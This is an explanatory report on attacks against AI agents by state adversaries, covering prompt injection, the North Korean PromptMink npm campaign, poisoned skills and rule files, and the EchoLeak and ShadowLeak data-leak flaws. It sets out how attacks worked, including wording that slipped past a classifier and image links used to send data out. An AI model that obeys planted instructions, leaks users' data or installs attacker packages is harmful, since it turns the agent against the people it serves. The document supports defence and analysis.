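# How state adversaries could attack AI agents: new attack surfaces and the defences considered

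## AI agents and what a state adversary brings

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, data and often memory. It takes several steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. A chatbot drafts a reply for the user to send, but an agent can also send the reply, change the record behind it and run a program to check the result. Agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

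A state adversary is an intelligence service, a military unit or a group working for a government. It has reason to target AI agents because an agent may read an organisation's mail and act with the organisation's permissions. Whoever controls what the agent reads, installs or trusts may control what it does.

An attacker can target an AI agent or use one as a tool. In the first case, the agent works for the victim, and the attacker tries to turn it against the victim's interests. In the second, the attacker is the agent's user and orders it to break into someone else's systems. The two can overlap, because an intruder who has misled a company's agent may use its access to go further into the company's network. ASD's ACSC likens such an agent to an insider threat, since its access is legitimate and it can appear to work normally.

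### One agent, one task

A shipyard that builds naval vessels might use an AI agent in its purchasing office. If a supplier writes that a batch of valves will arrive three weeks late, the purchasing officer might ask the agent to deal with the delay.

The agent first opens the e-mail and adds it to the context window, the text from which the model generates its next output. The context window already holds the officer's request and the developer's standing instructions. The model only produces text, so when the task calls for the order record, it writes a request in a fixed format. The software around the model then queries the database and puts the answer into the context window. The database is one of the agent's tools, the programs and services it can call. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates retrieval tools, which fetch information,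 from execution tools, which change something. Looking up the order is retrieval, while moving the delivery date in the production schedule is execution. A mistake in execution has effects outside the conversation.

The agent then stores a note that this supplier has now been late twice. Such notes make up its memory, which lasts beyond the session, so the software may load the note again next month when the officer asks which supplier to use. Finally, the agent hands one step to another agent, which reads the contract and reports whether the shipyard can claim a penalty. A simple agent uses a single model to plan and carry out the steps, while in the larger systems Kim and colleagues describe, one model plans and others carry out the steps. Either way, the model decides the sequence of steps as the work proceeds, whereas in ordinary software a programmer has largely fixed it beforehand.

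Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Before it, every new data source needed its own custom connection. As Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes it, a developer offers data or a service through an MCP server, and an AI application connects to that server as a client. The MCP project's documentation gives local files, databases and search engines as examples of what an application can reach this way, and both Claude and ChatGPT support the standard. One agent may therefore depend on servers from several outside parties. The rules for how servers check who is connecting are still changing. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, traced five stages in the specification and warned that older servers may lag behind.

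By the end of the valve task, the context window may hold seven pieces of text: the developer's instructions, the officer's request, the e-mail, the order record, the scheduling tool's response, an earlier note and the second agent's report. Only the developer and the officer should give the agent orders. People supply a pure chatbot's inputs by hand and have to read its answers to get any value from them, as Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) point out in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, a submission from the Center for a New American Security to the US government. An agent, by contrast, collects further inputs as it works and may take many actions before anyone checks them.

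Each of those inputs adds to the attack surface, which is all the points at which an outsider can influence a system or take something from it. The size of that surface depends more on the set-up than on the model. Kim and colleagues rate agents on seven dimensions: how far the agent can trust its inputs, how sensitive the data within its reach are, who sets the workflow, what actions it can take, how long its memory lasts, which tools it can call and what kind of user interface it has. More freedom on any of these makes the agent more useful and generally easier to attack. If the shipyard's agent could read only in-house records and draft replies for the officer to send, an outsider would have few ways to attack it. There would be many more if the same model had access to the open web and the payment system.

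### Why an e-mail can act as an order

A language model receives the instructions and data in its context window together, as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes which token is likely to come next. The officer's request and the supplier's e-mail are both part of that sequence.

Older software has suffered from a similar confusion. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of SQL, the language in which programs query databases, into a field on a web page, and a badly built site runs it as a command. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) puts attacks on language models in the same family and traces many computer vulnerabilities to the mixing of data with commands. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by passing the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never runs the text.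 *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent defence, because parameterised queries rely on a distinction between data and commands that databases make and models do not.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. It is direct when the attacker can write into the input that the user or operator gives the model, for example by typing to a company's customer-service agent. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the agent reads while working. David C gives the case of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One applicant, who has never had access to the recruiter's system, hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model complies. In the shipyard, the supplier's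 e-mail, the contract, the order record or the old note could carry such a sentence.

Developers wrap each piece of text in tags that identify it as system instructions, user request, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to rank these sources by authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model's internal representation of text reflects these tags. They put identical passages of web text into each kind of tag and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal values, to tell which tag surrounded a passage. Since the passages were the same, the probe could learn only from the tags' effect on those values. They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening and found that the way the text was written overrode the tags. The probe identified the model's reasoning as reasoning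 with an average probability of 85 per cent when the tags were correct and 83 per cent when there were no tags. When the researchers tagged the whole conversation as coming from the user, the reasoning passages still scored 85 per cent as reasoning and only 2 per cent as user text.

The same measure predicted whether attacks worked. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent in the group with the least confusion about roles to 70 per cent in the group with the most. These are laboratory results, and a probe needs access to a model's internals, so it cannot directly show what happens inside closed commercial models. The results do offer an explanation for why, as security researchers often find, a model resists familiar attacks but fails when they are reworded.

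An agent that obeys a planted instruction is what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its high privileges for someone who lacks them. The supplier cannot open the shipyard's files, but the agent can. David C writes that engineers can repair the fault that allowed the trick in an ordinary program, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so the sensible course is to limit what it could do when confused.

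### What a state adds

None of this requires a government, since anyone can send an e-mail. A state differs from other attackers in how often it can try, how long it can wait, what position it can attack from, whom it can compel and what it already knows.

The usual scale for comparing attackers comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Its report on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, defines five categories of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5), drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies (RAND, 2024). The categories describe operations, so a government's low-priority operation may rank well below OC5. Each category has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5), a set of protections that should stop attackers of that grade. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report on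 protecting research know-how, uses the same scale (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Attacker category | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
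| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Foreign intelligence agencies, leading state-sponsored groups | SL4: likely stops most standard state operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5: could plausibly stop most of them |

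The wording weakens from "likely" to "plausibly" at the top level, SL5. SL5 is also the least settled level in practice, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) only recently published a first revision of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

A well-funded attacker can afford many attempts. A model's output varies from one run to the next, so an attack that fails today may work tomorrow, and a low success rate protects less than it seems to. At the 2 per cent rate in the least favourable group of Ye and colleagues, an attacker would have a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries if each try were independent. Real attempts against one agent are not independent, and a run of failures may alert the defender. A well-funded service can get round some of these limits by rehearsing on its own copy of the product. Once it has developed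 a technique, it can also reuse it at little further cost, which is why RAND cautions against judging an attack by its full development cost.

Attacks that take effect long after they are planted suit a patient adversary. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found that 31 of 34 attacks on memory or stored documents took effect only when the agent later retrieved the planted material. A criminal who needs income soon may not want to wait that long. According to RAND, most of the long-running intrusions typical of state actors go undiscovered for years.

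A state may also have access inside networks and companies. RAND's top two categories include intercepting communications, and OC5 adds access that an intelligence service has developed over decades. The methods RAND lists include bribery, extortion and getting one's own candidate hired. Kim and colleagues distinguish external attackers, who can only plant content; user-level attackers, who can write to the agent; and internal attackers, who can reach its model or memory. They call internal attacks the most severe but less practical, which is fair for most attackers but doubtful for an intelligence service that can place an employee at a component supplier. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a systematisation of knowledge about agents' attack surface, divides adversaries into outsiders, providers of malicious content, supply-chain attackers, insiders and compromised outside services, and a state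 could act as all five in one operation.

A state can shield the people who carry out its operations from prosecution at home. RAND lists this "legal cover" among the resources of its upper categories. A government can also put pressure on firms within its jurisdiction, including those that run models, servers or software registries. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and it acknowledges that security will be much harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil.

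Intelligence a state has already gathered may matter more against agents than against other software. An intelligence service that has read a ministry's correspondence for years knows which suppliers it trusts, who approves payments and how the officials write. Ye and colleagues found that text gains authority by sounding like the right speaker, so this knowledge should help an attacker write such text. This is an inference, because they tested the style of roles such as "user", not of particular people.

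RAND built its scale around theft, so it covers only some attacks on agents. The 2024 report leaves out training data poisoning and any prompt injection that does not lead to code being run. A high grade also does not mean that an attack needs a state. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated compromising the software supply chain as highly feasible for every grade of attacker, but tampering with hardware as much harder for the lower two. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A short list of known state attacks on agents is therefore weak evidence that few have happened, although secrecy is not evidence that there have been many.

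### New weaknesses or old ones

Researchers disagree about how much of this is new. Dehghantanha argues that agents expose a "qualitatively different" attack surface because they make decisions, keep state between sessions and act through tools, which blurs the boundary between the model, the data and the machine that runs the code. Kim and colleagues also call the challenges fundamentally different from those of traditional software. Hayum and colleagues give the most concrete reasons. Nobody can fully specify an agent's behaviour or test it exhaustively, and an investigator cannot trace a failure to a line of code. A compromised agent may produce work that is only slightly wrong, and after retraining it, the developer cannot easily confirm that a weakness is gone.

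The opposing view is that AI agents face familiar security problems in a new setting. Confused deputy attacks and attacks through a supplier's component both predate language models. ASD's ACSC tells organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks because it considers AI systems to be fundamentally IT systems. In the same guidance, it acknowledges that agents are harder to secure than traditional systems, so the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Hayum and colleagues also accept that many of the underlying questions, such as who has access to what, are long-standing.

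Much of the dispute is about whether the old remedies still work. A company that already checks the origin of its software can apply the same checks to what its agents install. For prompt injection it has nothing comparable to the parameterised query, and David C doubts it ever will. It is therefore useful to ask in each case whether the same route of attack would exist if the target were ordinary software or a chatbot without tools. A stolen database password would work just as well against a shipyard with no agent, but an e-mail that causes the shipyard's records to leave the building without anyone opening an attachment or clicking a link works only if an agent reads it.

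The fullest catalogue available for this test is by Truong-Le and colleagues, who sorted 284 distinct attacks into eight classes by the mechanism that makes each work. The counts below are theirs. The answers in the last two columns come from applying the test roughly to each class.

| Class of attack | Attacks | Possible against ordinary software? | Possible against a chatbot without tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
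| Tools, MCP and actions | 70 | Partly: hostile code, but not a misleading description in plain language | No |
| Prompt injection and hijacked actions | 57 | No; SQL injection is the nearest relative | Partly: it can corrupt an answer but not cause an action |
| Supply chain, including "skills" (reusable instructions and scripts for agents) | 51 | Partly: hostile packages, but not written instructions | No |
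| Poisoned memory and stored documents | 34 | Partly: a false record, but not one that works as an order | No |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 24 | Partly: smuggling commands into a program is an old technique | No |
| Backdoors that wait for a trigger | 19 | Yes, in program code | Yes, though the result is only text |
| Attacks that pass between agents | 18 | Partly: worms spread between machines, but not through ordinary prose | No |
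| Manipulated goals and plans | 11 | No | No |

For ordinary software, five of the eight answers are "partly", which supports neither camp. The attack route is often an old one, such as a package, a record or a connection to a supplier, but plain language at the end of it can now set off an action. Defenders can still use what they know about guarding the route, but that knowledge helps less once the text has reached the model.

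The catalogue records what researchers have written about, and Truong-Le and colleagues say its counts do not measure how common or serious the attacks are in practice. The counts are also uncertain because identifying separate attacks was evidently harder than classifying them. Two people coded the sources independently, and only 164 of the 367 candidate attacks that either recorded appeared on both lists. Where both had recorded and classified the same attack, they agreed on its class 79 per cent of the time. The literature on defences is thinner. The sources link attacks to safeguards in 660 pairs but report tests of only 278, and the reviewers judged the protection strong in 32.

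## PromptMink: North Korean software packages aimed at coding agents

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and runs software and can install packages, the ready-made components that programmers use to build most programs. Many packages come from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, where anyone can publish. This allows supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches the victim through a component the victim gets from someone else. In September 2025 the security company ReversingLabs began detecting one such attack on npm, which it later named PromptMink and attributed to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. ReversingLabs researcher Pezo (2026) reported in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* that Anthropic's model Claude Opus had helped add one of the attack's packages to a cryptocurrency trading program.

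### Seven months of packages

The first package that ReversingLabs found, @hash-validator/v2, appeared in September 2025. It searched the victim's project folder for the types of file in which developers often keep passwords and keys, and sent any it found to the attackers. Soon afterwards the attackers published @solana-launchpad/sdk, a toolkit for Solana, a blockchain on which people issue and trade cryptocurrencies. The toolkit contained no malicious code of its own, but from version 1.0.2 it listed @hash-validator/v2 as a dependency, meaning that npm installed it automatically with the toolkit. Most of the dependencies in such bait packages were popular and harmless, which made the malicious one easy to overlook.

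Splitting the attack into two layers let the attackers repair it quickly. On 7 October npm removed @hash-validator/v2, twelve days after ReversingLabs first detected it as malicious. The attackers published a replacement, @validate-sdk/v2, the same day, with identical code and the same version number. They then released a new version of the toolkit that depended on the replacement, so the toolkit kept its name and whatever reputation it had gained. When JFrog, another security company, described part of the campaign on 20 November, the attackers updated a second bait package in the same way within the day.

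On 28 February 2026 a commit, a recorded change to a project's code, added the toolkit to openpaw-graveyard, an AI agent that trades cryptocurrency for its owner. The commit listed Claude Opus as co-author. Installing the trading agent now also installed @validate-sdk/v2, which the commit had not added directly. The malware could read the credentials that gave access to users' wallets.

The attackers kept changing the malware. Until January 2026 it was a script of about 5 kilobytes, scrambled to hide its purpose. They had apparently used a language model to scramble it, because one package's documentation still contained a generated question about whether to scramble that file too. In late February they published a Python version on PyPI and packed the npm script into a complete executable program. This increased the npm package's size to about 85 megabytes and made it conspicuous, so in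 March they switched to compiled add-ons written in Rust. By then the malware could copy whole projects, including source code, and install a key that let the attackers log in to the machine remotely, which would be as useful for espionage as for theft.

Over seven months, ReversingLabs counted 60 packages in more than 300 versions, served by over 20 internet domains and addresses, and saw no sign of the campaign stopping. Similar operations followed. In June 2026, JFrog found six npm packages that imitated a popular tool and its documentation and again used two layers, according to The Korea Herald's *N. Korean hackers use fake coding tools to steal company secrets*. Another campaign with North Korean links had poisoned over 7,600 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub by November, according to The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to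 Spread Malware* (2026).

### Why a coding agent is a different target

Developers also install packages without reading the code. They tend to go by reputation, according to research cited in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026). An agent that needs a package for a task may rely more on the documentation, since it can compare this text directly with what the task requires. Each PromptMink package came with a README (its introductory document) that the attackers had filled with praise for how well the package did its job.

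An attacker can also test and refine such a lure in advance, because coding agents often run on commercial models that the attacker can use too. Documentation that persuades the attacker's copy of a model may well persuade the victim's. Pezo considers this the main difference from deceiving people, whose reactions an attacker cannot test beforehand. The advantage is plausible, but ReversingLabs published no evidence that the group had run such tests.

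PromptMink did not need prompt injection, because the agent was already looking for a package with certain functions and the toolkit appeared to offer them. A filter that looks for planted instructions would not flag an ordinary product description. Bagmar and Saraf cite an experiment by Qu and colleagues in which explicit malicious instructions never succeeded against coding agents with strong defences. The same payload succeeded in 11.6 to 33.5 per cent of cases when hidden in documentation that the agents reused.

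Much of this would also work against a company that had no AI agents. The Hacker News, a security news site, describes a campaign called Contagious Trader that also paired a harmless wrapper with a malicious dependency. The new element is that a model chooses the package, and an outsider can study how it chooses. A chatbot without tools could recommend the toolkit, but a person would still have to install it.

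The attack did not require a state's resources either, since publishing on npm is free. North Korea's advantage was persistence. In graphalgo, an earlier campaign that ReversingLabs attributes to the same group, the operators invented companies that offered jobs to programmers and registered one of them as a real company in Florida. One graphalgo package was downloaded more than 10,000 times before the operators added malware, according to The Hacker News' *Lazarus Campaign Plants Malicious Packages in npm and PyPI Ecosystems* (2026). A criminal group could do the same, but would find it harder to wait that long.

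### How strong the evidence is

ReversingLabs published the packages' names, versions and digital fingerprints, which other researchers can check, so there is good evidence that the packages were malicious. The evidence that the attackers were aiming at coding agents is much weaker. Pezo infers this from the number of packages and the style of their documentation, and writes only that agents "might have been" the real targets. Persuasive documentation also attracts human developers, and the attackers in the JFrog case copied READMEs simply to look authentic.

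ReversingLabs found only two adoptions by agents. In January 2026, a bot called Zora described creating a cryptocurrency on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, and said that the toolkit had a function it needed. This is the bot's account of its own work, although its owner also commented on it publicly. The second adoption is the openpaw-graveyard commit. Its co-author label shows that Claude took part in the change, but not whether Claude or the developer chose the toolkit. Two is a minimum, because adoptions inside private companies would not leave public traces.

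Pezo also states that the packages deceived coding agents more successfully than people. This would be important if true, but the report includes no count of human victims for comparison. Bagmar and Saraf, who tested agents on similar attacks, did not compare them with people either.

ReversingLabs attributes PromptMink to Famous Chollima based on the attackers' infrastructure and habits. The attackers hosted servers on Vercel, a commercial service that the group has often used, and targeted cryptocurrency developers. Their servers had a characteristic set of addresses for receiving stolen data, and they spent six months developing a single package. The use of Vercel and the choice of targets are weak evidence on their own, because anyone can rent space on Vercel and many criminals want cryptocurrency. The server addresses and the overlaps with other campaigns attributed to North Korea are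 stronger evidence. PromptMink therefore counts as a state-linked incident, but the attribution comes from one company. News reports mostly repeat its findings, so they add little independent support.

Those reports also disagree about who Famous Chollima is. The Hacker News equates the group with Shifty Corsair, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* equates it with APT37, also called Reaper. The Hacker News attributed the graphalgo campaign to the Lazarus Group in February, but ReversingLabs attributed it to Famous Chollima in April. JFrog also linked the packages it reported in June to Lazarus. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon blamed yet another North Korean group for a surge of attacks on open-source packages. Security companies define groups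 by the activity they see, and some use Lazarus as a collective name. A North Korean origin is therefore better supported than any particular unit, and findings about one named group do not automatically apply to another.

ReversingLabs has a commercial interest in its recommendation, which is to connect coding agents to its own package-scanning service. It shows Google's Gemini advising against the toolkit after receiving data from that service. This shows that the connection works for a package the company had already flagged, but not how well the service protects against new malicious packages.

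### Invented names and planted instructions

Language models sometimes invent plausible package names, and an attacker who registers such a name first controls what the model's users install, without having to persuade the model to recommend it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave each of five recent models about 40,000 programming prompts and checked the packages they named against the live registries. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the mentions were of packages that did not exist, and 104 of the invented names came from all five models. A single registration could therefore reach users of several companies' models. Based on Churilov's pipeline, a similar search would cost about $1,160, which a hobbyist could afford.

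Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* shows how a hallucinated package name can spread. In January 2026 Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, found the non-existent package react-codeshift in 237 GitHub repositories. He registered it before an attacker could, and nobody was harmed. All the references went back to one commit of 47 model-written skills (instruction files for agents), which other users had copied without checking. An empty new package normally gets a burst of automated downloads on its first day and none afterwards, but this one kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen infers from this pattern that agents were following the instructions.

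Attackers have made little use of this route so far. Of 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, outsiders registered 25 within about six months, and Churilov could confirm malware in only one. The study tested models without tools. An agent that looks up a package before installing it may notice that the name does not exist, but the lookup offers no protection once an attacker has registered that name.

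Skills can also be malicious by design. The security company Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads in skills on public marketplaces, built to steal credentials, install backdoors or copy data out. Eight were still available on one marketplace, ClawHub, when Snyk published its findings. Daily submissions of new skills rose from under 50 in mid-January 2026 to over 500 by early February, probably far too many for anyone to read closely. A malicious skill does not need to contain malware. In experiments reported in *Trust Me, Import This* (2026), skills that existing scanners failed to catch steered coding agents towards packages chosen by the attacker during ordinary tasks.

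Attackers can also target coding agents through configuration files. Many agents read a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md when they start work on a project and treat it as guidance from the developer. In the TrapDoor campaign of May 2026, attackers hid instructions in such files. Unlike PromptMink, this was prompt injection, and it exploited files that agents have good reason to trust. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes an experimental method that uses such a file to make an agent import a package the attacker controls.

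A later incident combined several of these elements. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security described an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder containing instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to install a malicious npm package (*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, 2026). The news digest's Chinese edition, *AI 程式開發工具的擴充套件後門與惡意指引檔* (2026), reports that the file resembled ordinary engineering rules and also told Codex to connect to the attacker's MCP server. Codex follows such files only in trusted folders, but a Downloads folder counts as trusted once the user has worked there. Forever Security's product blocked the installation, and its researchers did not know how the file got there.

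Some attacks on the same files bypass the model's judgement. According to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, a worm called Miasma used configuration files for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and other tools. These files trigger a command automatically when someone opens a project or installs its dependencies. Teaching a model to recognise suspicious instructions would not stop this, because the surrounding software executes the command itself.

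### Defences for package selection

When Claude helped add the Solana toolkit in February, the toolkit was five months old, was available from the official registry and had no malicious code in its own files. A package with those properties passes several common checks.

An approved list restricts agents to packages that the organisation has reviewed. It stops invented names completely, since nobody would have approved a package that did not exist. To stop PromptMink, the list would have to cover exact versions and everything they install. A reviewer who examined only the toolkit would have found nothing wrong, and one who approved the first version by name would have let in the later version with the malicious dependency. Reviewing every dependency is a lot of work. Bagmar and Saraf cite a finding that installing the average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39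 maintainers. An approved list is most realistic for organisations such as defence contractors, which can accept a narrower choice of software and a slower pace.

Human approval of each installation is easier to set up, but the person sees little more than the agent did. A request to install a Solana toolkit in a Solana project looks reasonable. Eriksen observes that most people simply confirm such requests, and frequent prompts are likely to strengthen the habit. Approval is more useful if the person also sees the package's age, its source and the full list of new dependencies.

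The timing of a check also matters. Bagmar and Saraf gave several coding agents projects whose set-up documents pointed to misspelled, vulnerable or untrusted packages. Claude Opus 4.8 caught a package from an untrusted local server in all 10 runs inside Claude Code, which pauses for approval before running a command, but in only 9 of 30 runs inside Copilot CLI, which in this test ran commands immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught a package from an external server in every run in Copilot CLI and in none in Claude Code, which the researchers attribute to Copilot's built-in security instructions. A pause therefore helps, but it does not make one product safer against every attack. Warnings after installation often came too late, because packages can run code as they install.

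A waiting period restricts an agent to versions that have been public for some days, which gives others time to discover malware. It works well against attacks that spread fast and are quickly exposed. In 2026, malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package for connecting software to language models, were downloaded 119,000 times in under three hours. *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) reported that in October 2026 attackers placed a backdoor in a copy of the Claude Code extension on the marketplace of the code editor Cursor, where it stayed for about 11 hours. A one-day delay would have avoided both attacks.

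A one-week delay on new package versions would not have stopped PromptMink. The toolkit had been public for months, and an agent restricted to older versions of @validate-sdk/v2 would have received an older form of the same malware. Even the first malicious package stayed on npm for twelve days after ReversingLabs detected it, longer than the delay. Waiting also postpones security fixes unless the organisation makes exceptions for them, and a patient adversary can plan around a fixed delay.

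Automatic checks before installation can catch problems that people and models overlook. Bagmar and Saraf built a checker for Python that examines a package's name, age, source and known vulnerabilities, and blocks the install command if any of these fails. It caught 10 of 11 attacks and wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular packages. The researchers acknowledge that they tested it on the attacks it was designed for. Unless it also inspected every dependency, an npm equivalent would probably have let the Solana toolkit through, because the toolkit had a genuine name and was not new.

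Telling agents to be careful is a weaker substitute. When Bagmar and Saraf told three Codex models to look closely at package sources, detection of a hidden source rose from 0 to 93 per cent, but the models still installed a version with a known vulnerability every time. Other measures also cover only some attacks. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking package names as the model writes them, so that it cannot name a package that does not exist, but this would not stop PromptMink, whose packages all existed. Version 12 of npm blocks malicious scripts that run during installation, but the packages JFrog found in June avoided the block by running their code only when a program loaded them.

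Checking the toolkit and all its dependencies against a current list of known malware is the measure most likely to have stopped the February installation. ReversingLabs says its verdict on @validate-sdk/v2 had been public since the package's release. It proposes giving the agent such verdicts as information, which leaves the decision to the model. It would be safer for the installation software to check the list and refuse the package, whatever the agent has concluded from the README.

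## EchoLeak and instructions hidden in what agents read

PromptMink depended on coding agents that were already looking for a package. An office assistant is easier to reach because it reads what outsiders send to its user. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs, leak confidential data to the sender. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public on 11 June.

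### How EchoLeak worked

Before Copilot answers a question, the software around the model searches the user's mailbox, files and Teams chats and puts relevant passages into the context window. Although only employees can ask Copilot questions, anyone who knows an employee's email address can send text to the mailbox it searches.

Microsoft had installed a classifier to block e-mails that contained prompt injection. The researchers who discovered EchoLeak got past it by wording their instructions as a request to the human recipient and never mentioning AI, as they explain in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). The recipient did not have to open the e-mail. It stayed in the mailbox until the recipient asked Copilot a question to which it seemed relevant. The researchers made a match more likely by covering many everyday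 office topics in one long message.

Following the instructions, Copilot would pick out the most sensitive information in its context window and write it into the web address of an image in its answer. The user's browser would load the image automatically, sending the data to the attacker's server. Two safeguards should have prevented this. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from an approved list of sites, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it, so the data would leave through Microsoft's own systems. *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), reports that the e-mail also told Copilot not to cite it as a source, so the user would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image.

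The discoverers called this a "zero-click" attack. The user doesn't have to click anything, but the attack works only if they later ask Copilot something. Reddy and Gujral assume the victim does so at least occasionally. The attacker receives only what is in the context window at that moment, which could include the whole chat history and any documents Copilot had just retrieved, but not the entire mailbox.

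EchoLeak was an experiment on a commercial product, and Microsoft reported no known use of it against customers. Microsoft runs the service, so it was better placed than anyone else to look for victims. The seriousness of the flaw is less clear. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5.

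Much of the attack relied on the incomplete link filter and the overly broad list of approved sites, which are ordinary web security faults that programmers know how to repair. The new part was that a plain e-mail could trigger the attack, with Copilot as the confused deputy. Copilot could not send e-mail, but data could still leave through the chat window, so an organisation that checked only Copilot's list of tools would have missed this route.

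A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user connected it to Gmail. An e-mail with invisible text could make the agent search the inbox and then visit a web address containing what it had found. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that this request came from the provider's servers, so the victim's own computers and network monitoring might have recorded nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Again, there was no evidence of victims.

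### Three conditions for data theft

On the day of the disclosure, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. A few days later, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) described the three features that these attacks share and that let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Copilot had all three, since it could read the user's files, it read e-mails from strangers, and its answers could make the browser contact an outside server.

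The rule is useful because removing any one condition prevents this kind of theft, even if the model still obeys planted instructions. But each removal makes the assistant less useful. An assistant without private data cannot answer questions about the user's work. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts, but the shipyard's purchasing officer needs help with those e-mails. Blocking the routes by which data can leave usually limits the assistant least, although EchoLeak shows that a developer can easily overlook one.

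The three conditions apply to theft. If an agent can pay bills or delete files, untrusted content alone can lead it to do damage. A planted instruction can also distort an agent's answer, which may be enough for the attacker if an official relies on it.

### What the web scans found

Reports of hidden instructions on live websites increased in 2026. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. It first looked for typical phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, then used its Gemini model to judge whether each passage was out of place, and had people check the results. The number of malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not give the starting number, and the archive does not cover most social media.

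Most of the injections Google found were harmless or commercial: pranks, notes on how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business, and requests that AI agents stay away. A few were designed to steal data or delete files, but most appeared to be experiments by individuals. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft techniques that researchers published in 2025. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are becoming more capable and attackers can automate their work.

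In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes a page with full instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment and another with a command to delete what looks like a backup folder. Other examples are hard to take seriously as attacks. One hidden passage asks for a poem about corn, and another wants the word "cows" inserted into summaries. A supposed attempt to steal a secret key mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking competition.

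The largest academic measurement suggests that website owners copy injections from one another, so the shared wording that Sewani found on several sites, and took as a sign of organised tooling, is weak evidence of a common operator. For that study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. They confirmed about 15,400 injections, and 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of them. The most common template, found on 373 hosts, only asks for random numbers. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares reports by Forcepoint and Google and notes that neither found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

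Injections are also still rare. In the Common Crawl part of their data, Khodayari and colleagues found them on 9,676 pages, about 8 in every million. Site operators had placed four-fifths of these. The researchers then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injections, in 5,200 trials. Smaller models complied with the injections in up to 8 per cent of cases when given the page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the input preserved the page's structure.

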